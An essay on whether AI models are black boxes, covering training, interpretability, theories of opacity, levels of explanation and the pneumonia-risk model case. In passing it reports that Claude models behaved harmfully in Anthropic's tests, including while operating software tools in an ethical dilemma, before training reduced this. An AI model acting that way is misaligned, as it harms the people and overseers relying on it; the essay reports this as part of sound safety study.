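# Are AI systems black boxes? How far objectives and training data explain what they do

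## How AI models are trained, and the two claims about understanding them

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. Many people use the term for modern artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people who build these models accept the description. Others in the field reply that people chose what each model should be good at and what data it would learn from, that much of its behaviour traces back to those choices, and that every number inside it is open to inspection. The two sides agree on nearly all the facts about how developers make a model.

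### From random numbers to a working model

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application. It multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a few simple fixed functions, and repeats this through a series of layers to produce numbers that represent the output. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and they determine what the network computes. With different parameters, the same code turns the same input into a different output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, contrasts neural networks, which learn how to do a task from data, with ordinary software, for which a programmer writes the instructions by hand.

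A model's parameters usually start as random numbers. Training, rather than a person, then adjusts them to minimize a quantity called the objective, or loss function. For a language model, this measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a model that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the". The loss is then high, so training adjusts the parameters to make "the" less likely in that place and "be" more likely.

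The arithmetic is short. If the network gave probability *p* to the piece of text that in fact came next, the loss on that prediction is −ln *p*. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The training program then works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. This is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter, and the program moves each parameter a small step downhill:

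new value = old value − (step size × slope)

Then it does the same with the next piece of text. Practical training programs refine the size of the step but follow the same principle.

In *microgpt*, a post of February 2026, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of Python. His model learns from a list of names to produce plausible ones, one letter at a time. According to The Daily Compress' summary of the post, also titled *microgpt* (2026), the list has 32,000 names, and the model has 27 symbols (the alphabet and a marker for the boundary of a name) and 4,192 parameters. With random parameters, the model gives each symbol about the same probability, so the loss is about ln 27, or 3.3. After 1,000 adjustments, each on a single name, the loss is about 2.37. This means that the average (geometric) probability the model gives the correct next symbol has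 risen from a bit under 4% to a bit over 9%.

A person can read the 200 lines in an afternoon, and they contain no rules about spelling, such as which letters may follow a *q* or how names tend to end. Whatever the finished model has learned about spelling is in its 4,192 numbers, which most readers could not interpret from a printout. Karpathy's remark that "everything else is just efficiency" is fair for the basic algorithm, but a commercial model has billions of parameters, and its developers put it through several further stages that the script leaves out.

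### The stages of a language model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) across most of the text its developers have gathered. This stage uses the most data and gives the model most of its general knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use, however. Given a question, it may well write more questions instead of an answer, because text that lists questions continues that way. CSET adds that such a model struggles to refuse harmful requests and has not yet learned to work through problems step by step.

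All the training that developers do after pretraining is called post-training. Part of it is fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a smaller set of examples that the developers have chosen, such as good answers to typical requests. OpenAI used only about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Manning's textbook chapter *Alignment through principles*.

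In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output without an example answer to copy, the output receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring kinds of output become more frequent. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because people can't rate millions of answers by hand. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. CSET describes a simple case in which a model complies with a request for hate speech, a person marks the answer as bad, and the update makes such answers rarer. The reward scores each answer as a whole and does not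 identify which features earned the score.

The system prompt comes last and changes no parameters. It is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, and the model processes both together. An example from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows how instructing a model differs from training it. Anthropic's staff wrote *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the values and conduct they want from the model, and they use it in training. *Claude's new constitution*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier form of this document before Anthropic had published it. The text was not in the system prompt. Training had encoded it in the parameters closely enough for the model to recite it at length. The published version runs to over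 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

Nobody writes a language model's parameters, but its developers write or choose a great deal else. They write the code, including the architecture, which is the layout of the layers. They set the objective, select the data, decide what earns a reward and draft the system prompt. They may add constraints, meaning rules on training or use, such as a filter that keeps certain documents out of the data. They also choose how the finished system picks its next token. Always taking the most likely one tends to produce repetitive text, so the software often draws at random from several likely ones.

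A developer's written intentions are therefore weaker evidence about a model than a programmer's code is about a program. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes a constitution of this kind as an input to training, not a statement of how the model will behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's training methods are "imperfect and imprecise".

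Part of the difficulty is generalisation, which is how a trained model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. Nearly everything users ask is new in this sense, so a model that could not generalise would be useless, but developers do not directly choose how it generalises. Askell and colleagues worry, for example, about training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even where this does the person no good. This might teach the model something much broader, that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it. That example is a conjecture, but Anthropic also reports a measured case, in which the effect was favourable. Its researchers trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. When they tested it in a very different setting, where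 the model itself faces the dilemma while operating software tools, the rate of harmful behaviour fell to zero. This is a developer's report on its own product, and a zero on one test does not rule out the behaviour elsewhere. Still, the researchers called the result surprising even though they had chosen the data with a purpose in mind.

### "Grown more than they are built"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known statement of the first claim in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Amodei writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and he thinks they are right to be alarmed.

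Amodei starts by comparing AI with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say "at a specific or precise level" why it chose certain words over others, or why it made a mistake in a task it usually gets right. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah: these systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener picks the species, supplies water and light, and puts up a trellis. These choices determine roughly where the plant will grow, but its exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain even afterwards. Similarly, developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model develop from these without anyone having designed them.

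In a footnote, Amodei compares AI models to economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain, which people understand in principle but not in detail. He thinks the missing detail matters because developers who cannot see the mechanism cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so they struggle to rule it out. Lenders may also be unable to use a model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. He bets that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, since he says Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage, although a chief executive has little to gain from telling customers that he cannot explain the product.

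Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, repeated the claim in October 2026. He calls it a true truism that "neural networks are grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge". In his view, developers understand that the models work without truly understanding how. Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented" in technology, but Ball points out that people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. I think Ball has the stronger argument, or at least that the steam engine shows this kind of ignorance can be temporary. Ball also observes that researchers, unlike biologists, have "perfect information" about what happens inside a neural network and that their difficulty is making it useful, which fits the second claim just as well. He was responding to an essay by the researcher Nick Cammarata, who suspects that networks are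 much easier to interpret than the field has assumed.

### "A complex box"

The second claim is stated unusually clearly in the transcript of a Canadian House of Commons ethics committee hearing on 30 April 2019 (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2019). The committee heard from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) and scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Committee member Raj Saini asked him to explain the "black box problem", which sounded to Saini like an algorithm that runs on poor data and produces a result everyone takes for granted.

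Bengio rejected the term "black box" and told the committee that an AI system is "a complex box". He said we know a lot about how the result comes about, because it follows from optimising an objective, such as making the prediction error small on a large dataset. Developers can measure how many errors the system makes on new cases before anyone uses it. They can also look at every number it computes and, for a particular decision, find out which input variables mattered most and how they influenced the answer.

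In the same answer he conceded the other half, saying more or less that these systems "are not completely designed by humans". People designed how the systems learn, he said, but figuring out what they learn takes much more effort.

That is very close to Amodei's plant and trellis analogy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, likewise describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood", although a report with so many contributors may not reflect his own view on every point.

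The date of the hearing matters a little because Bengio was describing systems that "can be very good at a particular task", and his main example was an insurer's model for setting premiums. Such a model has a limited set of named inputs, so it makes sense to ask which of them drove a decision. That question is harder to ask about a chatbot, whose input may be thousands of tokens of conversation and whose output may be an essay. His points about the objective and the visible numbers apply equally to today's models.

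Bengio wanted companies to document their data, where it came from, how they trained the system and what objective they used, so that an expert could spot a likely problem and test for it. He did not think it reasonable to demand a detailed explanation of every decision. In the insurance case, a model that never receives a customer's race may still infer it from the neighbourhood, and someone who knows the data and the objective has good reason to check. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further and treats inscrutability as a product of human choices about how to build and use software.

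Amodei and Bengio therefore disagree less about what is known than about how useful that knowledge is. Bengio thinks the objective reveals a lot about what a system is trying to achieve, while Amodei thinks developers who know the objective still can't foresee the behaviour that worries them most. A case at Anthropic gives some support to both views. *Teaching Claude why* describes the two main hypotheses the company's researchers had when Claude models behaved harmfully in tests. Either their own rewards were accidentally encouraging the behaviour, or it came from pretraining and the later stages had failed to discourage it. They now believe the second explanation is largely right. They traced the behaviour to a stage of training, as Bengio would expect, but they had to investigate to do so, even though the company had chosen both the data and the rewards. Neither claim settles how much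 of a model's behaviour follows from its makers' choices.

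## What it means to call a system a black box

Bengio rejected the term "black box" because people can look at every number inside an AI system. The term comes from electrical engineering, where nobody could look inside the box.

### The sealed box

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, describes an engineer who is given a sealed box with input and output terminals. He can apply any voltage, observe what comes out, and try to work out what the box contains. Ashby mentions a literal case in which someone had to decide whether to send a faulty secret bomb-sight for repair or scrap it, without opening it. He thought much of daily life was similar. For example, a child learning to open a door works the handle and watches the latch without ever seeing the mechanism between them.

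The engineer's only evidence is a record of inputs and outputs over time. One of Ashby's examples has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. After 17 readings, the engineer lists which output followed each combination of output and input. For example, f with α was always followed by f, and f with β by h. Seven of the eight combinations occur, and each is always followed by the same output, so the engineer can predict the next output in those seven cases without knowing what is inside the box. The eighth combination, g with β, never occurred, and the engineer can't produce it because no input brings g back once it has passed.

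Even a complete table of a system's behaviour would not show how it is wired. Ashby gives the example of a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both switched on. Two contacts in a row will do this, and so will any number of more elaborate networks. An experimenter outside the system can learn only what comes from "re-coding the protocol; all that, and nothing more", where "protocol" is Ashby's name for the record.

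The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined black and white boxes in a footnote to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). A black box performs a definite operation, but we may know nothing about the structure that performs it. The makers of a white box build in the relation between input and output, following a structural plan, to get a result they chose beforehand. Wiener also described how an engineer can make a white box imitate a black one by feeding the same random electrical noise into both and adjusting the white box until it does the same job, though its internal structure "may be vastly different".

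A trained neural network fits neither definition. Anyone with the parameter file has complete information about the network's structure, so it isn't a black box in Wiener's sense, but it isn't a white box either because nobody planned how those parameters would turn a question into an answer. People now broaden the meaning of one term or the other to include such networks, which explains a good part of the argument over whether AI systems are black boxes.

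### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) uses "black box" in its usual modern sense, which is broader than the one engineers use. It covers sealed devices as well as devices that people can open and inspect but nobody understands. Philosophers call this lack of knowledge opacity, and Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it in 2016.

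A system can be a black box for three reasons. The first is secrecy, when a company or a government knows how the system works and won't tell. The second is lack of expertise, since published code doesn't help someone who can't read it. The third is scale and complexity, which can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding the system. Burrell attributes this third kind of opacity, in machine learning, to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a huge number of quantities and the way people reason. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and teaching people or hiring an expert solves the lack of expertise, but neither does much about complexity.

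Size is part of the difficulty. A person reading one parameter a second, day and night, would need about 32 years for each billion. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, write that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, so a full review could be out of date before anyone finished it. But size can't be the whole difficulty, because a person reading at the same pace would finish the 4,192 parameters of Karpathy's name generator in 70 minutes and probably still be unable to say what the model had learned about spelling.

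### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what skilled people with full access to a program may still not know about it. They may not know which algorithm it carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. They may know the algorithm but not how the code carries it out. Or they may understand both but not know what happened on a particular run, with particular data on a particular machine. Creel calls these three kinds of knowledge functional, structural and run transparency, and argues that a person can have any one without the others.

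Her examples come mostly from science. Climate modellers join separate models of clouds, oceans and ice, then patch the joins with fixes that work but have no principled basis. A programmer can read each patch, but the patches make it hard to see what algorithm the whole model follows. In cosmology, researchers compared two standard software packages that should have given the same results for the same model, and found coding errors that the field had not known about. Knowing the intended algorithm had not been enough to know what the code did. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data even if the program is faultless.

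Creel also points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters downhill, as in Karpathy's 200 lines. The learned algorithm is the procedure that the model runs with its finished parameters when someone uses it. Bengio's claim to know a lot about how a result comes about is strongest for the learning algorithm, while Amodei's complaint is about the learned one. Creel says that a person with the weights and an image could in principle trace every artificial neuron's response through to the final label. That person still might not know why the network got the label right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network would sort the same images differently.

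### Unknown or unknowable

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguishes what a person does not know about a process from what they could not know. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether to accept the result. It is essentially opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could not possibly know all those elements. Both definitions are relative to a person, so the same system can be opaque to a customer and clear to its designer. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity also comes in degrees, which makes it easier to describe someone who understands part of a network.

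Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for anyone to follow. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can check it afterwards from the logs. The obstacle is the amount of checking, which for some programs would take longer than a human lifetime.

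Wood and Rebera apply a similar distinction to AI and conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their argument for opacity in principle is weaker than it sounds. They count a system as opaque in principle if people do not yet know the mathematics that governs it, and they add that people need not have overseen how the system set its weights. Both may be true of a language model without making it impossible to understand.

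Humphreys allows that essential opacity can end. If mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, he writes, the opacity of the link between the model and its application would disappear. He also allows that people differ over which elements are relevant, as when one mathematician insists on checking a step in a proof that another finds trivial. If every multiplication in a language model is relevant, the opacity is permanent, because no person will ever know them all. But researchers might find a shorter description that captures what matters, and then most of the multiplications would be as irrelevant to a user as individual air molecules are to a sailor. Nobody has shown whether such a description exists for a whole language model.

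Opacity is also different from unreliability. Doboszewski and Elder consider machine-learning tools that turn sparse, noisy telescope data into pictures of black holes. They argue that astronomers can establish whether such a tool is reliable without understanding how it works inside, as long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. Creel is less satisfied with checking results alone, because scientists can often verify a computation only with another computation, and seeing the process helps them catch unintended results. Her cosmology example supports both sides. The researchers caught the errors by comparing outputs, but only because they had a second package to compare with.

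### Three systems

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin discussed it as a black box because it is secret. According to Doboszewski and Elder's account of her argument, people without proprietary access can't see how COMPAS works, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. If so, publishing the program would be enough for an outside expert to trace how the answers on the form produce a score.

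Rudin also cites a short list of if-then rules that reportedly predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. If that holds up, courts could use a model that a defendant can read, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the rule list would not reveal how COMPAS itself works, for the same reason that Ashby's table of behaviour doesn't reveal the wiring. Equally accurate models can also make different predictions. If two scores are each right about 70 defendants in 100 but make their 30 mistakes on different people, they disagree about 60 of the 100. The rule list is good evidence that the task doesn't require an incomprehensible model, but it does little to explain why COMPAS gave a particular person a high score.

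Publishing the formula would also not fix a problem that Creel raises about risk scores in general. These scores often use the number of prior arrests, so if police are more likely to arrest people of one race than another for the same crime, the scores will reflect that difference. Someone could study the algorithm and the code without finding this fault, because it comes from how officials collected the data. Creel treats this as a matter of run transparency, and Bengio had this sort of fault in mind when he asked companies to document where their data came from.

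A language model behind a paid interface is much closer to Ashby's sealed box. The customer sends text and receives text back, but can't see the parameters and may not see all of the instructions that the company adds. The company can also replace the model with a new version, and the same question may get different answers on different days. When a box seems to contradict itself, Ashby suggests that the experimenter either look for a missing variable or stop trying to predict each step and look for stable averages. A chemist taking the first approach might find that an erratic reaction becomes regular once traces of chloride are taken into account. A customer can take the second by sending one prompt several hundred times and counting the answers, which accounts for the random choice of tokens. Finding the missing variable is harder if it is a hidden instruction or an unannounced update,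 because only the company can confirm it.

Still, outsiders can learn a lot about a model by questioning it patiently. Richard Weiss got Claude to recite an early form of its constitution, though he had no access to the model's parameters. But the outputs alone couldn't rule out that Claude had invented a plausible text, so Anthropic had to confirm it.

Outsiders can also try a version of Wiener's imitation method. Creel describes a program called LIME, which builds a simple model of how a complicated one behaves near a single case. If a medical system diagnoses flu, LIME fits a weighted sum to the system's answers for similar inputs, and the doctor can read the weights as a rationale for the diagnosis. The diagnostic system itself may contain no such reasons in a form that people can read, since it weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. LIME's model is a white box that matches the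 black box for inputs close to one patient's, but it may not match for the next patient.

The same language model is also opaque to the company's own engineers, but not because of secrecy, since they have the parameters, the instructions and the records of each run. A customer who obtained all of this would be in the same position and could make Amodei's complaint.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it, record every intermediate number and change any parameter to see what happens. Developers who release the parameters often keep the training data secret, but nothing about a given run is hidden. Even so, an expert can't state the rules by which the model turns a question into an answer, although researchers can now interpret parts of some networks. In Creel's terms, the expert can have run transparency, and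 structural transparency at least in the sense of being able to trace each step, without functional transparency.

### "White boxes"

In a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that neural networks should be called white boxes rather than black boxes, because developers can read and change every parameter.

Training relies on this access as well as inspection does, because the program needs the slope of the loss for every parameter before it can adjust them. Parents and employers can't adjust a brain this way, so they use instructions, rewards and punishments, and watch what the person does. Belrose drew this contrast in a comment under Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, which is the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's reply to the pair's essay. She maintained that their arguments did not depend on future AI resembling a language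 model, and should hold in a wide range of cases as long as developers align the system by "white-box optimization" and not by "carrot-and-stick incentives or prompt engineering".

Critics of the white-box label reply that having access to a system is not the same as understanding it. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, had already questioned the habit of treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and govern it. Humphreys quotes an older version of the point from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of computer tape, and a person could search it without ever recognising turbulence or temperature, because complete data about the molecules does not include the concepts needed to understand the water as a whole.

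The water example is partly encouraging for Belrose and Pope, since physicists do have those concepts. Full access also lets researchers look for equivalent concepts more easily in a neural network than in a brain, where they can't record every cell or rerun the same moment with one connection altered. That access is a reason for hope, though how much depends on whether the research keeps up with the models.

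Belrose and Pope's argument is stronger as a claim about control than about understanding. The training program can make an unwanted answer less likely without anybody knowing which parameters produced it or why, much as a patient can recover on a drug whose mechanism is unknown. But the slopes are calculated from the loss on examples the developers chose, so they show how to change the model's behaviour on those examples. The developers still have to find out what else the change has done. They would not need to do this with a white box as Wiener defined it, because its makers would have planned the relation between input and output from the start.

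The table sorts the three systems by what a particular person is missing, since a remedy for one person may do nothing for another.

| System, and for whom | Kind of opacity | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, for a defendant's expert | Secrecy about the formula; run opacity if nobody recorded how officials gathered the data | Publication of the formula, and records of how officials gathered the data |
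| Language model behind a paid interface, for a customer | Secrecy about parameters, added instructions and version, with complexity behind it | Disclosure removes the secrecy and leaves the complexity |
| The same model, for the company's engineers | Complexity: they lack functional transparency | A description of the learned algorithm that people can follow and check |
| Open-weight language model, for a member of the public | Lack of expertise, with complexity behind it | Training or expert help removes the first and leaves the second |
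| Open-weight language model, for an expert | Complexity, and often secrecy about the training data | A description of the learned algorithm, and publication of the data |

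## What counts as explaining a model's behaviour

Suppose a language model continues "to be or not to" with "be", and someone asks why. An explanation based on the objective is that training adjusted the model to predict the next piece of text, and "be" is the best prediction here. An explanation based on the training history is that the line from *Hamlet* appears many times in the text the model learned from. An explanation based on the mechanism would identify the parts of the network that turned those five words into a high probability for "be", and describe how they did it.

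All three answers can be true at once, and a person may know one without the others. Developers know the objective because they wrote it. They know the history only in outline, because nobody has read all the data. They usually know least about the mechanism.

### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) gave the best-known account of why one device may need several explanations, using a supermarket cash register as his example. What he called the computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules of shopping require addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits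 from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, which may differ even when the steps are the same, as when a child adds with a pencil.

Marr thought the computational level mattered most. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", when the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's levels to AI and put the training objective at the computational level. They consider the objective a good place to start because it is the one thing about a language model that people understand well, having defined it themselves.

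A training objective matches Marr's idea of a computational theory only loosely, though. Marr points out that his shopping rules provably allow only one operation. A training objective scores a network on a set of examples, and two networks can earn the same score while computing different things on other inputs. Even a correct statement of the problem doesn't determine the algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain combines the images from two eyes, both based on the same computational theory, and it took experiments on human perception to show that the first was wrong.

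Marr's scheme describes a finished device and has no separate level for training history. The 2025 paper *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* includes part of that history at the top, computational level, where it counts what networks learn to approximate, such as English, computer code and mathematics, as part of the explanation. This is reasonable, because "predict the next token" is the same objective whether the data is poetry or code, so the objective explains little without the data.

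The mechanism covers two of Marr's levels, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and the circuits they form at the implementation level. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat the computer chips as the physical substrate and the network's matrix multiplications as the algorithm. On their reading, people know the hardware, the algorithm and the objective, but still fail to predict many of the model's behaviours. They lack the learned algorithm in Creel's sense, a description somewhere between the multiplications and the answer. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, avoid the dispute by treating mechanisms as nested, so that no single level is the mechanistic one. For example, a neuron's firing is one step in a brain circuit, and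 it has its own mechanism in the cell's ion channels.

### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the electricity through the machine, which would work in principle but take absurdly long. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that each part does its job. From the intentional stance, the player would treat the computer as a rational opponent that wants to win, and work out its best move. Dennett adds that the player can do this without deciding whether the computer really has beliefs or desires.

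Dennett's design stance depends on knowing a system's functional parts. Developers know the parts of the training program but mostly don't know those of the network it produces. Explaining the network's behaviour from its objective therefore doesn't usually count as taking the design stance, even though designers chose the objective. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance", although people had written those programs by hand.

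Explaining a system's behaviour by its objective is more like taking Dennett's intentional stance. The explanation assumes that the system is good at something and derives what a good system would do, so it is wrong wherever the system falls short. Dennett thinks the assumption is safest when there is a reason for it. For instance, an observer who found evidence of natural selection on a strange planet would expect its creatures to cope well with common events in their surroundings. Training gives a similar reason to expect a network to be competent, at least on inputs like those it was trained on.

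### A short recipe for a long result

In 2019 the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that understanding how a neural network comes about may be a better goal than understanding the finished network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and its architecture, objective and learning rule fit on a couple of pages. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. There may be no short way to write that down, because there may be no short way to describe what everything looks like. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, with rules of development and learning that are far simpler than the connections they produce.

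The obvious objection is that knowing how to make something does not explain how it works. Someone who runs the 100 lines of code again, with the same data and the same random starting numbers, gets a second copy of the network but understands it no better. Neuroscientists had already met this problem. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training examples, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

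A phenomenon called grokking illustrates the objection. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise its training examples, then it abruptly began to get new examples right. The code, data and objective did not change, so someone who knew only those could not tell whether the network was recalling memorised answers or calculating them.

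Grokking is also weak evidence against Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about finished networks. When a network groks, its internal complexity usually drops, as if a compact method had replaced a long list of memorised answers. Some trained networks may therefore have shorter descriptions than their parameter counts suggest, though researchers have mostly studied grokking in small networks on simple tasks.

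The short recipe also leaves out its longest part, the training data. Karpathy's name generator needs its list of names as well as its code, and the list contains many more letters than the finished model has parameters. Lillicrap and Kording are right that the learning rule is easy to understand, but most of what a network learns comes from the data, which may be as hard to summarise as the weights.

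### The pneumonia model

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows what each kind of answer contributes. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

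The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. A hospital that relied on this rule might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

The explanation from the history is that hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population, and the records reflected this. The explanation from the objective is that the models learned to predict deaths among patients who had already received whatever care their doctors chose. The researchers wanted to know how dangerous the illness would be before anyone decided on care, and they used recorded deaths as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. By the standard of the objective, the asthma rule wasn't an error. Caruana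 (2022) says in slides for a talk that a model with this pattern is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

The mechanism in the rule-based system was the rule itself. In logistic regression it was a negative weight on asthma, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive. For the neural networks, they only inferred that the pattern was there. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", while slides by Caruana (2017) use the weaker "probably". Researchers could have checked without understanding the network's internals, by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the network again, but they first had to know that asthma was the entry to change.

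That knowledge came from the readable rules. The researchers had the data and had chosen the objective, and doctors knew that asthmatics went to intensive care, but nobody connected these facts until they saw the rule. The data then explained the problem very well. The researchers also had several ways to fix the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatics, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also get more aggressive treatment and so look safer than they were.

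In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and fitted a model that is both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each fact, plus a few terms for pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Here each *f* is a different curve, which a doctor can look at and redraw. Adding one point to the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern showed up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these two patterns too, and recommend further investigation.

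### A tendency or a single output

The asthma curve explains why the model tends to give asthmatics a lower score, other things being equal. It doesn't explain why a particular asthmatic got a high score, which may be due to a dangerous fever. To explain that, someone has to compare all the terms for that patient to see which contributed most.

Caruana and colleagues did this with a second model, which predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Two of their patients had almost the same predicted chance of return, about 93%. For one, the largest contributions came from 40 past hospital stays, 19 in the last year. For the other, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, mostly for cancer and its treatment. "Patients with many past hospital stays tend to come back" is a fair summary of the model but would be a poor explanation of the second patient's score.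 Even a complete breakdown explains only the prediction. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model is not causal and that doctors must work out for themselves why a patient is likely to return.

A theory can also be right about tendencies and fail on individual cases. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, cite a study of image-recognition networks as models of human and monkey vision. The networks predicted which object categories the humans and monkeys would confuse, but not which particular images.

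Part of a single chatbot output may have no explanation of the kind people want. If the model gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the software randomly draws the second, an explanation can cover why that word had a 30% chance, but not why it was drawn instead of the first.

### Prediction, intervention and specificity

A complete explanation isn't necessarily a good one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a full record of a network's calculation amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. Such a record is rarely illuminating. A useful explanation leaves out most of the calculation, so people need a way to tell whether it kept the right part. Williams and colleagues propose judging ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Three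 tests along these lines apply to all explanations, including those based on the objective and the training history.

An explanation passes the prediction test if it lets someone predict what the model will do in cases that weren't used to form it. Ku and colleagues describe a good example. Some of them had reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought to be irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, which people presumably write more often than 29, and 17% of the time when the answer was 29.

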